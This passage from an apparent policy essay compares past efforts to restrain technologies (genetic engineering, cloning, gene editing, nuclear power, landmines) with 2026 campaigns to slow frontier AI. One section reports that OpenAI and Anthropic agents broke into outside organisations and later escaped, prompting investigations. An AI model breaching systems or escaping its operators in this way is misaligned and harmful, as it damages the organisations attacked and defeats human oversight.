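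The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was less willing to leave the matter to scientists. When Harvard planned a secure laboratory for this work, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. A review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard months of evidence. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, which the council wrote into law in February 1977. The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but the city's rules also applied to companies.

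Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, partly because biologists lobbied against them. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. New tests had suggested that the early fears were exaggerated, and nobody was known to have fallen ill. Commercial interest was also growing. Genentech, founded in 1976, was using bacteria to make human insulin two years later, and its share price more than doubled on the morning it went public in 1980.

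In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright attributes much of the loosening of the rules to commercial and professional interests. It is hard to separate their effect from the effect of the evidence, because both favoured looser rules. Biologists never had to decide what to do about an experiment that looked both dangerous and profitable.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and a federation of American biology societies soon endorsed a voluntary five-year moratorium. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998. Ian Wilmut, who led the Roslin team, also opposed cloning humans.

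Scientists gave up almost nothing by showing this restraint. Few people wanted a cloned child, and any clinic that offered one could have expected many miscarriages and deformities. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it.

Research cloning had much more support. Scientists hoped to clone human embryos, let them grow for a few days and extract stem cells for studying or treating disease. Many opponents of abortion thought this was even worse than cloning a baby, because it meant creating embryos in order to destroy them.

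In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty that would ban only the cloning of babies. The United States, Costa Rica and their allies insisted on banning cloning for research as well, while Belgium, Britain and others wanted to protect it. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the decision. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Its wording was vague enough for each side to interpret as it liked. Britain voted against it and continued to license research cloning.

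The US Congress got stuck in the same way. The House voted twice to ban both kinds of cloning, but the Senate never agreed, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby. Governments could probably have had a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly all of them opposed, if supporters of a complete ban had not held out for one. The lack of a treaty has mattered little so far because hardly anyone wants a cloned baby.

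### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

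Professional norms had failed to stop him. Several American scientists had known of the plan and some had advised against it, but none spoke out publicly. To support the work, He Jiankui even cited a report by the American national academies that had listed conditions for future trials. There was little medical need for the work, since clinics already had a simpler way to protect the girls from their father's HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

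In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They exempted laboratory research and asked each government to make its own pledge instead of waiting for a treaty. No global moratorium followed, although about 70 countries had rules against the practice by 2020, by the count of the ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues.

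In May 2025 two scientific societies and an industry association for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year halt to heritable human gene editing. Many of their members develop treatments that alter a patient's own cells without affecting the patient's children. These members had a financial reason to support the halt, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their business.

By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working on embryo editing. Preventive had raised $30 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among its backers. Preventive says it will not go beyond research until the technique is safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials of embryo editing, so a company that wanted to run one soon would have to go abroad.

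Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on an inherited disease, because clinics can usually select an unaffected embryo. Many more might pay for a taller or cleverer child if that became possible. The norm against heritable editing has held fairly well since 2018, but it has not yet faced demand on that scale.

### The pause letter and the staff statement

Biologists agreed to pause some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 because almost nobody had money at stake. AI researchers made their first prominent attempt at a pause in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT had set off a race for customers. An open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

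More than 1,000 experts signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning (Fortune, 2023). No leading company paused. Most signatories had no control over the training they wanted to stop, unlike Berg's co-signatories, who had stopped their own experiments. Elon Musk, who also signed, was setting up a new AI company, xAI, at about the same time.

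Three years later, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms building the most capable systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control.

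The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, in case it became necessary. This was much less than asking for a pause, and they did not promise to stop anything themselves, which probably explains how executives of competing companies could all sign. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race, but that no company or country would stop alone.

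### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for Anthropic, although he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he gave regulators no particular violation to investigate. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

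Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from growing anger about data centres and from a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show that he was right.

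His colleagues' reaction is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as believing that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, but he was in a very good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan, and he said it did not while still employed there.

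Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Benton had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every company to underinvest in safety, and that it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

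David Robinson, who announced his departure from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, made a more specific criticism. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His main objection, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures.

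Robinson wanted AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear power plants do. Legislators could write that standard into law by requiring inspections and licences, and a company that met the requirements could keep building. Campaigners for a ban can use his evidence, but his remedy is not a ban.

### Pressure from staff who stay

Some employees have supported prohibition without resigning. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, according to AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Endorsing a ban on your own employer's project takes some courage, and far fewer people have done it than signed the July statement.

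OpenAI's staff had more success with a smaller demand, that the company explain its links with the pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the group $25 million. Employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the links at a tense meeting in May 2026, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI stated that it had never given to a super PAC and that the Brockmans' support was personal. But Transformer found that one of the group's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder".

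Seven OpenAI employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing group, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). By the start of October, Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", as *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports. This was a real victory, but OpenAI gave up little, since Brockman kept his money and no product changed.

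Employees and researchers have also stopped projects. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which supplied AI to the American military, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. That spring, 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture and to a shortage of skilled people, which made companies afraid to lose them.

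The victory at Google did not stop the technology, because other contractors took over Maven. In 2018, during a later dispute over a censored search engine for China, two Google employees warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Their bargaining power may also be temporary. If the companies are as close to automating AI research as the July statement suggests, they will soon need fewer researchers, and a threat to stop work will have less effect. OpenAI has reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they disclose.

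### Whether to leave

On 8 October 2026 Bengio advised safety-minded employees to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he ignored warnings for years because he loved his research. Coxon had earlier described fatalism at Anthropic, where people who thought the race might end in disaster kept their heads down and tried to make their own part of it safe.

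Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the advice, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and invites readers to join that effort.

The best argument for staying is that the company would replace a worried safety researcher who left with a less worried one. If everyone who shared Coxon's fears had left, Hubinger could not have confirmed them from inside, and nobody would have confronted Lehane. But a company can point to its safety staff to reassure customers and legislators, even if it overrules those staff.

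Whether quitting restrains a company probably depends on the job. An engineer who makes models more capable slows the company a little by leaving, as long as such people are scarce. A safety researcher who leaves may remove one of the few internal checks, unless, like Benton, they go on to examine the same companies from outside. Companies can easily absorb departures that happen one at a time. The KAIST boycott worked with only 50 people because they acted together and said what would bring them back.

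### The executives' call for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

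*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up, but not for a halt. Amodei expects that "progress will still seem fast", and he still hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies decide how to control it through private agreements.

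The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with each other, and four public statements on the same day may not amount to an agreement. If the companies did agree, citing the danger of AI may be a poor defence. In 1978 an engineering society argued that it could forbid competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Berg's letter did not raise this problem, because university biologists were not selling anything. Self-regulation by agreement is therefore legally riskier for AI companies than it was for the scientists at Asilomar.

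Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude against competitors.

The suspicion that a slowdown would serve the leading companies is reasonable for some rules but not others. Licences and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they can protect incumbents. A limit on the most capable models instead holds back the leaders while everyone else catches up. A private agreement among the leaders could suit all of them, since each could spend less on the race without falling behind the others. President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that strict regulation would bankrupt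 the companies asking for it.

Self-interest also does little to explain the employees' actions. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Cerón Uribe endorsed a bill that would let courts dissolve his employer. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending rules to its own advantage. Those critics can reasonably doubt his remedy and still take his warning seriously, because he is telling customers and investors that his own industry is moving too fast to be safe.

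## Political openings in nuclear power and in AI

A warning from an insider gets results only if someone in government is able and willing to act on it. In the 1970s, tens of thousands of people marched against nuclear power in both France and West Germany, with similar fears and tactics. France built a nuclear industry that supplies most of its electricity, while Germany passed a law to end nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. Because the movements were alike, political scientists have looked to the countries' institutions to explain the different outcomes.

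### Kitschelt's four countries

The best-known study of political openings for antinuclear movements is Kitschelt (1986), *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, which compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Kitschelt rated each country on how open its politics was to outside demands and how able its government was to carry out policy. *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) lists the criteria. Politics is more open if, for example, there are many parties or the legislature is independent of the executive. A government is less able to carry out policy if administration is decentralised, if the government has little control over the economy, or if judges are independent of the government.

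| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out policy? | Expected strategy | Expected policy gains | Average reactor delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Work within the system | Large | 26 months |
| United States | Yes | No | Work within the system | Small | 86 months |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Small | 16 months |
| West Germany | No | No | Confrontation | Small | 56 months |

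The delays are for reactors originally due for completion between 1976 and 1980.

Kitschelt expected large policy gains only in Sweden, where campaigners could get a hearing and the government could deliver what it promised. He expected American campaigners to get plenty of hearings but little new policy. In France and West Germany, where campaigners were shut out of ordinary politics, he expected them to try to change the system itself, for instance by forming green parties.

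Opponents could also win without changing official policy, by obstructing a nuclear programme that the government could not push through. American reactors ran more than seven years late, compared with little more than one year for French reactors.

Four countries are too few to prove much, and France had other advantages, such as a single state-owned utility that repeatedly built the same few designs. Honda also reports the objection that fixed institutions cannot explain why the same movement does better at some times than at others. Later scholars therefore added allies to the theory, especially whether the large Social Democratic parties supported the movement.

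In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb tested these ideas on 18 rich democracies. He calculated what share of its planned reactors each country had given up before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. That share was largest where politicians were split over nuclear power. Public hostility also mattered, but the strength of the movement by itself did not. The Dutch movement did well although it was only moderately strong, while the much stronger French one achieved almost nothing.

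Movements did best where they were trying to keep nuclear power out altogether, as in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. Kolb argues that this was because these governments had not yet spent much money on it.

Protest may itself have split the politicians, so the correlation does not show that a movement must wait for a split. Kolb and Kitschelt also classify West Germany differently. Kolb counts federalism and strong courts as points of access for campaigners, and so puts the country among the most open. Kitschelt treated decentralised administration and independent judges as obstacles to carrying out policy. Both readings are reasonable, but if the same court can count as either a point of access or an obstacle to policy, the theory is better at explaining results than at predicting them.

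### The American route: delay without a ban

American opponents of nuclear power could contest both of the federal permits a utility needed, one to build a reactor and another to run it. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered the environmental effects of reactors, and the commission issued hardly any licences for about eighteen months while it rewrote its rules. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, but Congress never passed a national ban.

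Campaigners had to learn a lot to use these openings. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how activists at Diablo Canyon in California and Seabrook in New Hampshire became experts on each plant's faults and on regulatory law. They rarely won outright, and Kitschelt noted that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

Even a lawsuit that failed could cost a utility money by delaying construction, because the utility paid interest on a half-built plant that earned nothing. Interest rates rose steeply in the late 1970s, while electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and from 1979 they ordered no more for almost thirty years.

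The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how an accident could create a new opening. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but federal regulators began to require detailed evacuation plans around every plant. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stood, had no authority over reactor safety, but it controlled the police and the roads. In 1983 it decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in evacuation planning. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, then agreed to close it before it had sold any power commercially.

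### Germany's route to a legal phase-out

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in Baden-Württemberg. The police removed them, but within days several thousand people reoccupied the site and stayed for most of the year. In March a court withdrew the order that had allowed construction to begin immediately.

The next confrontation, at Brokdorf in the north, made nuclear power a national issue. In autumn 1976 the authorities announced the construction permit only after builders had moved in equipment overnight behind police lines. Two weeks later, ten thousand people turned up, and some fought the police. State branches of the Social Democrats and the Liberals, the two parties in the federal government, then began to turn against nuclear power.

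German courts rejected every challenge to reactors as long as all the parties supported them. In 1977, with politicians divided, the courts suspended construction at several sites, including Brokdorf. The Brokdorf judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians had not agreed on it. The government also made new permits conditional on a workable plan for nuclear waste, and issued no construction permits between July 1977 and July 1982. Kolb cites a 1981 estimate that delays and added safety requirements had raised the cost of nuclear electricity from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour.

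French campaigners had none of these means of influence. French courts could review little except whether officials had followed the licensing procedure, and they dismissed or rejected nearly all the suits. The French parties treated nuclear power mostly as a question of who should own the industry. In 1977 a large demonstration at Malville turned violent, and the movement never fully recovered. Protests at Brokdorf had been violent too, but German campaigners had potential allies in the governing parties.

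Activists and their allies founded the German Greens in 1980, and the party entered the federal parliament in 1983. In 1998 it joined a national government led by the Social Democrats. That government negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2002. The law forbade new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce.

Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of twelve years in late 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Two weeks after the accident her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the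 end of 2022. After Russia cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three running until 15 April 2023.

The last reactor closed 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. Protest started the process, but campaigners also needed a party that could join a government, an existing law and an accident just before an election.

### Do accidents produce bans?

If accidents caused bans by themselves, each of the three would have had roughly the same effect everywhere.

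| Country | After Three Mile Island (1979) | After Chernobyl (1986) | After Fukushima (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stricter safety rules | No major change | More safety rules; regulators licensed new reactors in 2012 |
| Sweden | Referendum in 1980, then a plan to close all reactors by 2010 | Plan for early closures, later dropped | No ban |
| West Germany, later Germany | Lower Saxony dropped a plan to reprocess nuclear fuel | Social Democrats adopted a phase-out as policy | Phase-out by 2022 |
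| Italy | Programme continued | Referendums in 1987, then closure of all reactors | Referendum blocked a revival |
| France | Programme continued | Programme continued | Promise to reduce nuclear power's share, later dropped |

The countries that suffered the accidents did not ban nuclear power. Japan shut its reactors for safety checks and began restarting them in 2015. Ukraine ran the last reactor at Chernobyl until 2000. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today. In 2024 its owner agreed to reopen it to power Microsoft's data centres.

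An accident seems to speed up a decision that a country was already close to making. Germany had passed a phase-out law nine years before Fukushima, and Italy let citizens force a referendum. A phase-out can also be reversed. Sweden's parliament adopted one soon after an accident abroad, but in 2010, when the country had closed only two reactors, it voted to allow replacements.

Campaigners who hope that an AI disaster will bring a halt should therefore have the law, allies and procedure ready beforehand. Even then, an accident may bring only stricter safety rules, as Three Mile Island mostly did in the United States. According to The Nation, a Republican Congress attacked even those rules in the 1990s.

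### The economic explanation

Many energy analysts think that economics stopped reactor construction in the United States and that protesters took the credit. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. The timing counts against their view, because utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, but the accident could still have prevented a recovery.

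Kolb replies that the costs were partly political, because lawsuits and safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. This is fair, but regulators also tightened the rules because they found real defects, and protesters did not cause high interest rates or weak demand. In the United States, economics probably mattered most, with protest making a bad investment worse.

Economics explains Germany's phase-out much less well. By 2011 the owners of the remaining reactors had long since paid off the construction costs and wanted to keep running them, but parliament voted to close them.

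The American route would be difficult for a campaign against AI, because delay does the most damage to businesses that are already struggling. OpenAI still loses money, but in September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Investors who expect enormous profits can absorb the cost of many lawsuits.

### Incidents and divided politicians in 2026

The American opening of autumn 2026 began with the AI companies' own failures. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organisations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). *Scoop* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These incidents varied widely in severity,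 and not all were break-outs.

OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. So a leading company can stop training voluntarily, but it also decides when to resume. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, but no American agency had a similar power over AI.

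Movements did not cause these incidents but used them well, as PauseAI's surge of sign-ups showed. Polls found widespread alarm. Coxon's resignation, which drew even more attention, was one employee's decision.

Politicians were divided too, and Kolb's results suggest that this kind of division is the most useful opening for a movement. Trump's adviser David Sacks opposed strict rules, while Steve Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, yet Hashim and Irwin report that the industry's main super PAC spent $200,000 supporting him. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves, but the party's likely presidential candidates avoided endorsing Sanders's call for a pause.

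These divisions were mostly about how strictly to regulate AI, and only a few politicians wanted a halt. They also existed within both parties, whereas the sharpest conflicts in Kolb's study were between major parties.

Trump changed his tone on AI several times, but his policy changed less. In June he signed an order that aimed to promote AI innovation and reduce burdensome regulation while strengthening computer security, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). On 14 September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By October he had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting commissioned a report on the risks of AI, including loss of control, and began work on an incident-reporting system. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", Reuters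 reported, but later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

### How the White House Accord could absorb pressure

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so no court will enforce it. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

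The companies had some reason to act on it. On 3 December, Reuters reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could find dangerous practices that a company had missed or hidden, but a company could pass every audit and still train a superintelligence.

The Accord could relieve political pressure much as Reagan's arms talks did. A legislator who feels obliged to act can point to the auditors and wait for their reports. Voters who were frightened in September may assume that someone is now in charge. Sacks had already said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Amodei, who also signed, called the pact only "a start".

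An earlier set of promises from AI companies is not encouraging. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to President Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Congress did not turn these commitments into a general law on advanced AI, and two of the companies that made them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had their break-outs in 2026.

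Voluntary agreements can lead to binding ones. In 2000 the German utilities negotiated a phase-out agreement that set a limit for every reactor, and parliament made it law within two years. The Accord sets no limit on what companies may build, but it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so campaigners can ask each signatory which law it would accept. They can also publicise broken promises, which are easier to explain to voters than a forecast of extinction.

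### The midterms and the incoming Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House.

The movement against superintelligence can claim little of this. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports that the technology writer Casey Newton thought voters were punishing Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and that anger at the administration's support for AI also contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the Democrats' win partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim concluded that AI did not decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Local campaigners won the votes on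 data centres.

The election result still creates political openings. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who can hold hearings and demand documents. The new majority can also investigate, negotiate over spending and block nominees, as Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, will be in the majority. Senator Ed Markey has suggested, jokingly, that Democrats will issue a great many subpoenas. A subpoena could reveal how much a company knew about its agents before they escaped, and a hearing might bring national attention to it.

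Passing a ban would be much harder. Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each house. If Democrats won the seats Hashim projected and all voted for the ban, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim predicted that a milder bill regulating the most capable models would pass in early 2027, and that Trump might sign it.

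Newton warned that AI could follow the same path as social media, which alarmed politicians after 2016 but which Congress never meaningfully regulated. Judges and juries have done most of the regulating. They may do the same with AI, since eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Such a case can make a company pay or change a product, but it is a poor tool for preventing a disaster that has not happened yet.

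A federal law could also close some openings. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the states' differing rules to survive the midterms but thinks a national standard is possible. If that standard overrode state laws, campaigners would lose the legislatures where they can most easily get a hearing.

In Kitschelt's terms, the United States is still open to outsiders and poor at carrying out policy. This helped opponents of nuclear power because utilities needed permission to build a reactor, so a stalemate caused by vetoes, courts or divided powers usually meant no reactor. AI companies can train models without permission, so the same kind of stalemate lets them continue and protects them from a ban.

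Data centres are an exception because they need local permits. A law like the Sanders-Casar bill would also require a company to get a federal charter before it could build advanced AI. Winning a licensing system might therefore matter more in the long run than the system's first rules, because campaigners could contest licensing decisions, and companies would fight the system for the same reason.

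Kolb found that preventing a technology is easier than abandoning it, which is only partly reassuring for opponents of superintelligence. Nobody has built one yet, so they are in a similar position to the Danish opponents of nuclear power. But investors have already paid for much of the research and many of the data centres meant to produce one, so the companies have as much reason to resist as the owners of half-built reactors had.

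### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the model's developer must assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, fine their developers and restrict access to the European market. The Act does not forbid superintelligence, but European campaigners can ask the Commission to use these powers, while American campaigners have no such regulator to ask.

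Opponents of AI in the EU have fewer political openings than opponents of GM crops, who only had to win over a few governments. A general-purpose AI model needs no prior approval that a member state could hold up, and the Commission alone supervises its developer's duties under the AI Act. Normally, only the Commission can propose a new EU law. A million citizens can petition it to propose one, but it does not have to agree.

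The British political system is almost the opposite of the American one. Kolb classes it among the relatively closed systems where the antinuclear movement failed. A prime minister with a secure majority can quickly pass a law that would take years in Washington, but can just as easily ignore a campaign. ControlAI's hundred or more supporters in Parliament can ask questions and table amendments, but they cannot defeat the government in a vote it is determined to win. If the government changed its mind, it could stop work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, although Google could move much of that work to California.

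## International bans and the states that refuse them

A company can escape a national ban by moving its research abroad, so campaigners usually end up asking for a treaty. Only governments can propose a treaty's text, vote on it and sign it.

### How campaigners get a treaty

National groups usually begin by forming a transnational coalition, so that officials in many capitals hear the same demand. The coalition then looks for sponsoring governments, often small or medium-sized ones, to host meetings and circulate a draft. The sponsors also have to choose a forum. Any member can block a decision in a forum that works by consensus, while a majority can finish a treaty in one that allows votes, though it cannot make the other states join. Campaigners therefore also try to stigmatise the weapon, so that even governments outside the treaty find it embarrassing to use.

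Most causes never get this far. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why activists take up some issues and ignore others that look just as serious, and found that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups wait for their endorsement, and the gatekeepers prefer issues that suit their mandate and their existing partners. For example, a handful of academics had warned about autonomous weapons for years before Human Rights Watch published a report on them in November 2012, and an international campaign launched the following spring.

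The movement against superintelligence developed mostly outside this network. The Future of Life Institute is an exception, because it has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons and knows the diplomats who work on the issue.

### How campaigners built the case against landmines

When six organisations began the landmine campaign in 1992, they already had evidence from the field. In 1991, Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had estimated that at least one in every 236 Cambodians had lost a limb, mostly to mines. ICRC surgeons kept records of their patients, and the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month worldwide. Campaigners also repeated a figure of more than 100 million mines in the ground, which was little more than a guess and probably far too high. The surgeons' records mattered more because a defence ministry could not easily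 dispute them.

Survivors also argued for a ban. Tun Channareth, a former Cambodian soldier who had lost both legs, travelled to diplomatic meetings to do so. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited amputees and a minefield in Angola, and television showed the visit worldwide.

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price explains how this evidence came to stigmatize landmines. Campaigners tied the case against mines to a rule that governments already accepted, that soldiers must distinguish between fighters and civilians. Price calls this technique grafting. Mines cannot make this distinction, and they may explode years after a war has ended. Once people saw mines this way, the burden of justification shifted from activists who wanted a ban to governments that wanted to keep mines.

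Campaigners disputed the military value of landmines. In 1996 the ICRC published a retired British brigadier's study of how armies had used mines in 26 conflicts. It concluded that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome, and dozens of military officers endorsed it.

### The move to Ottawa

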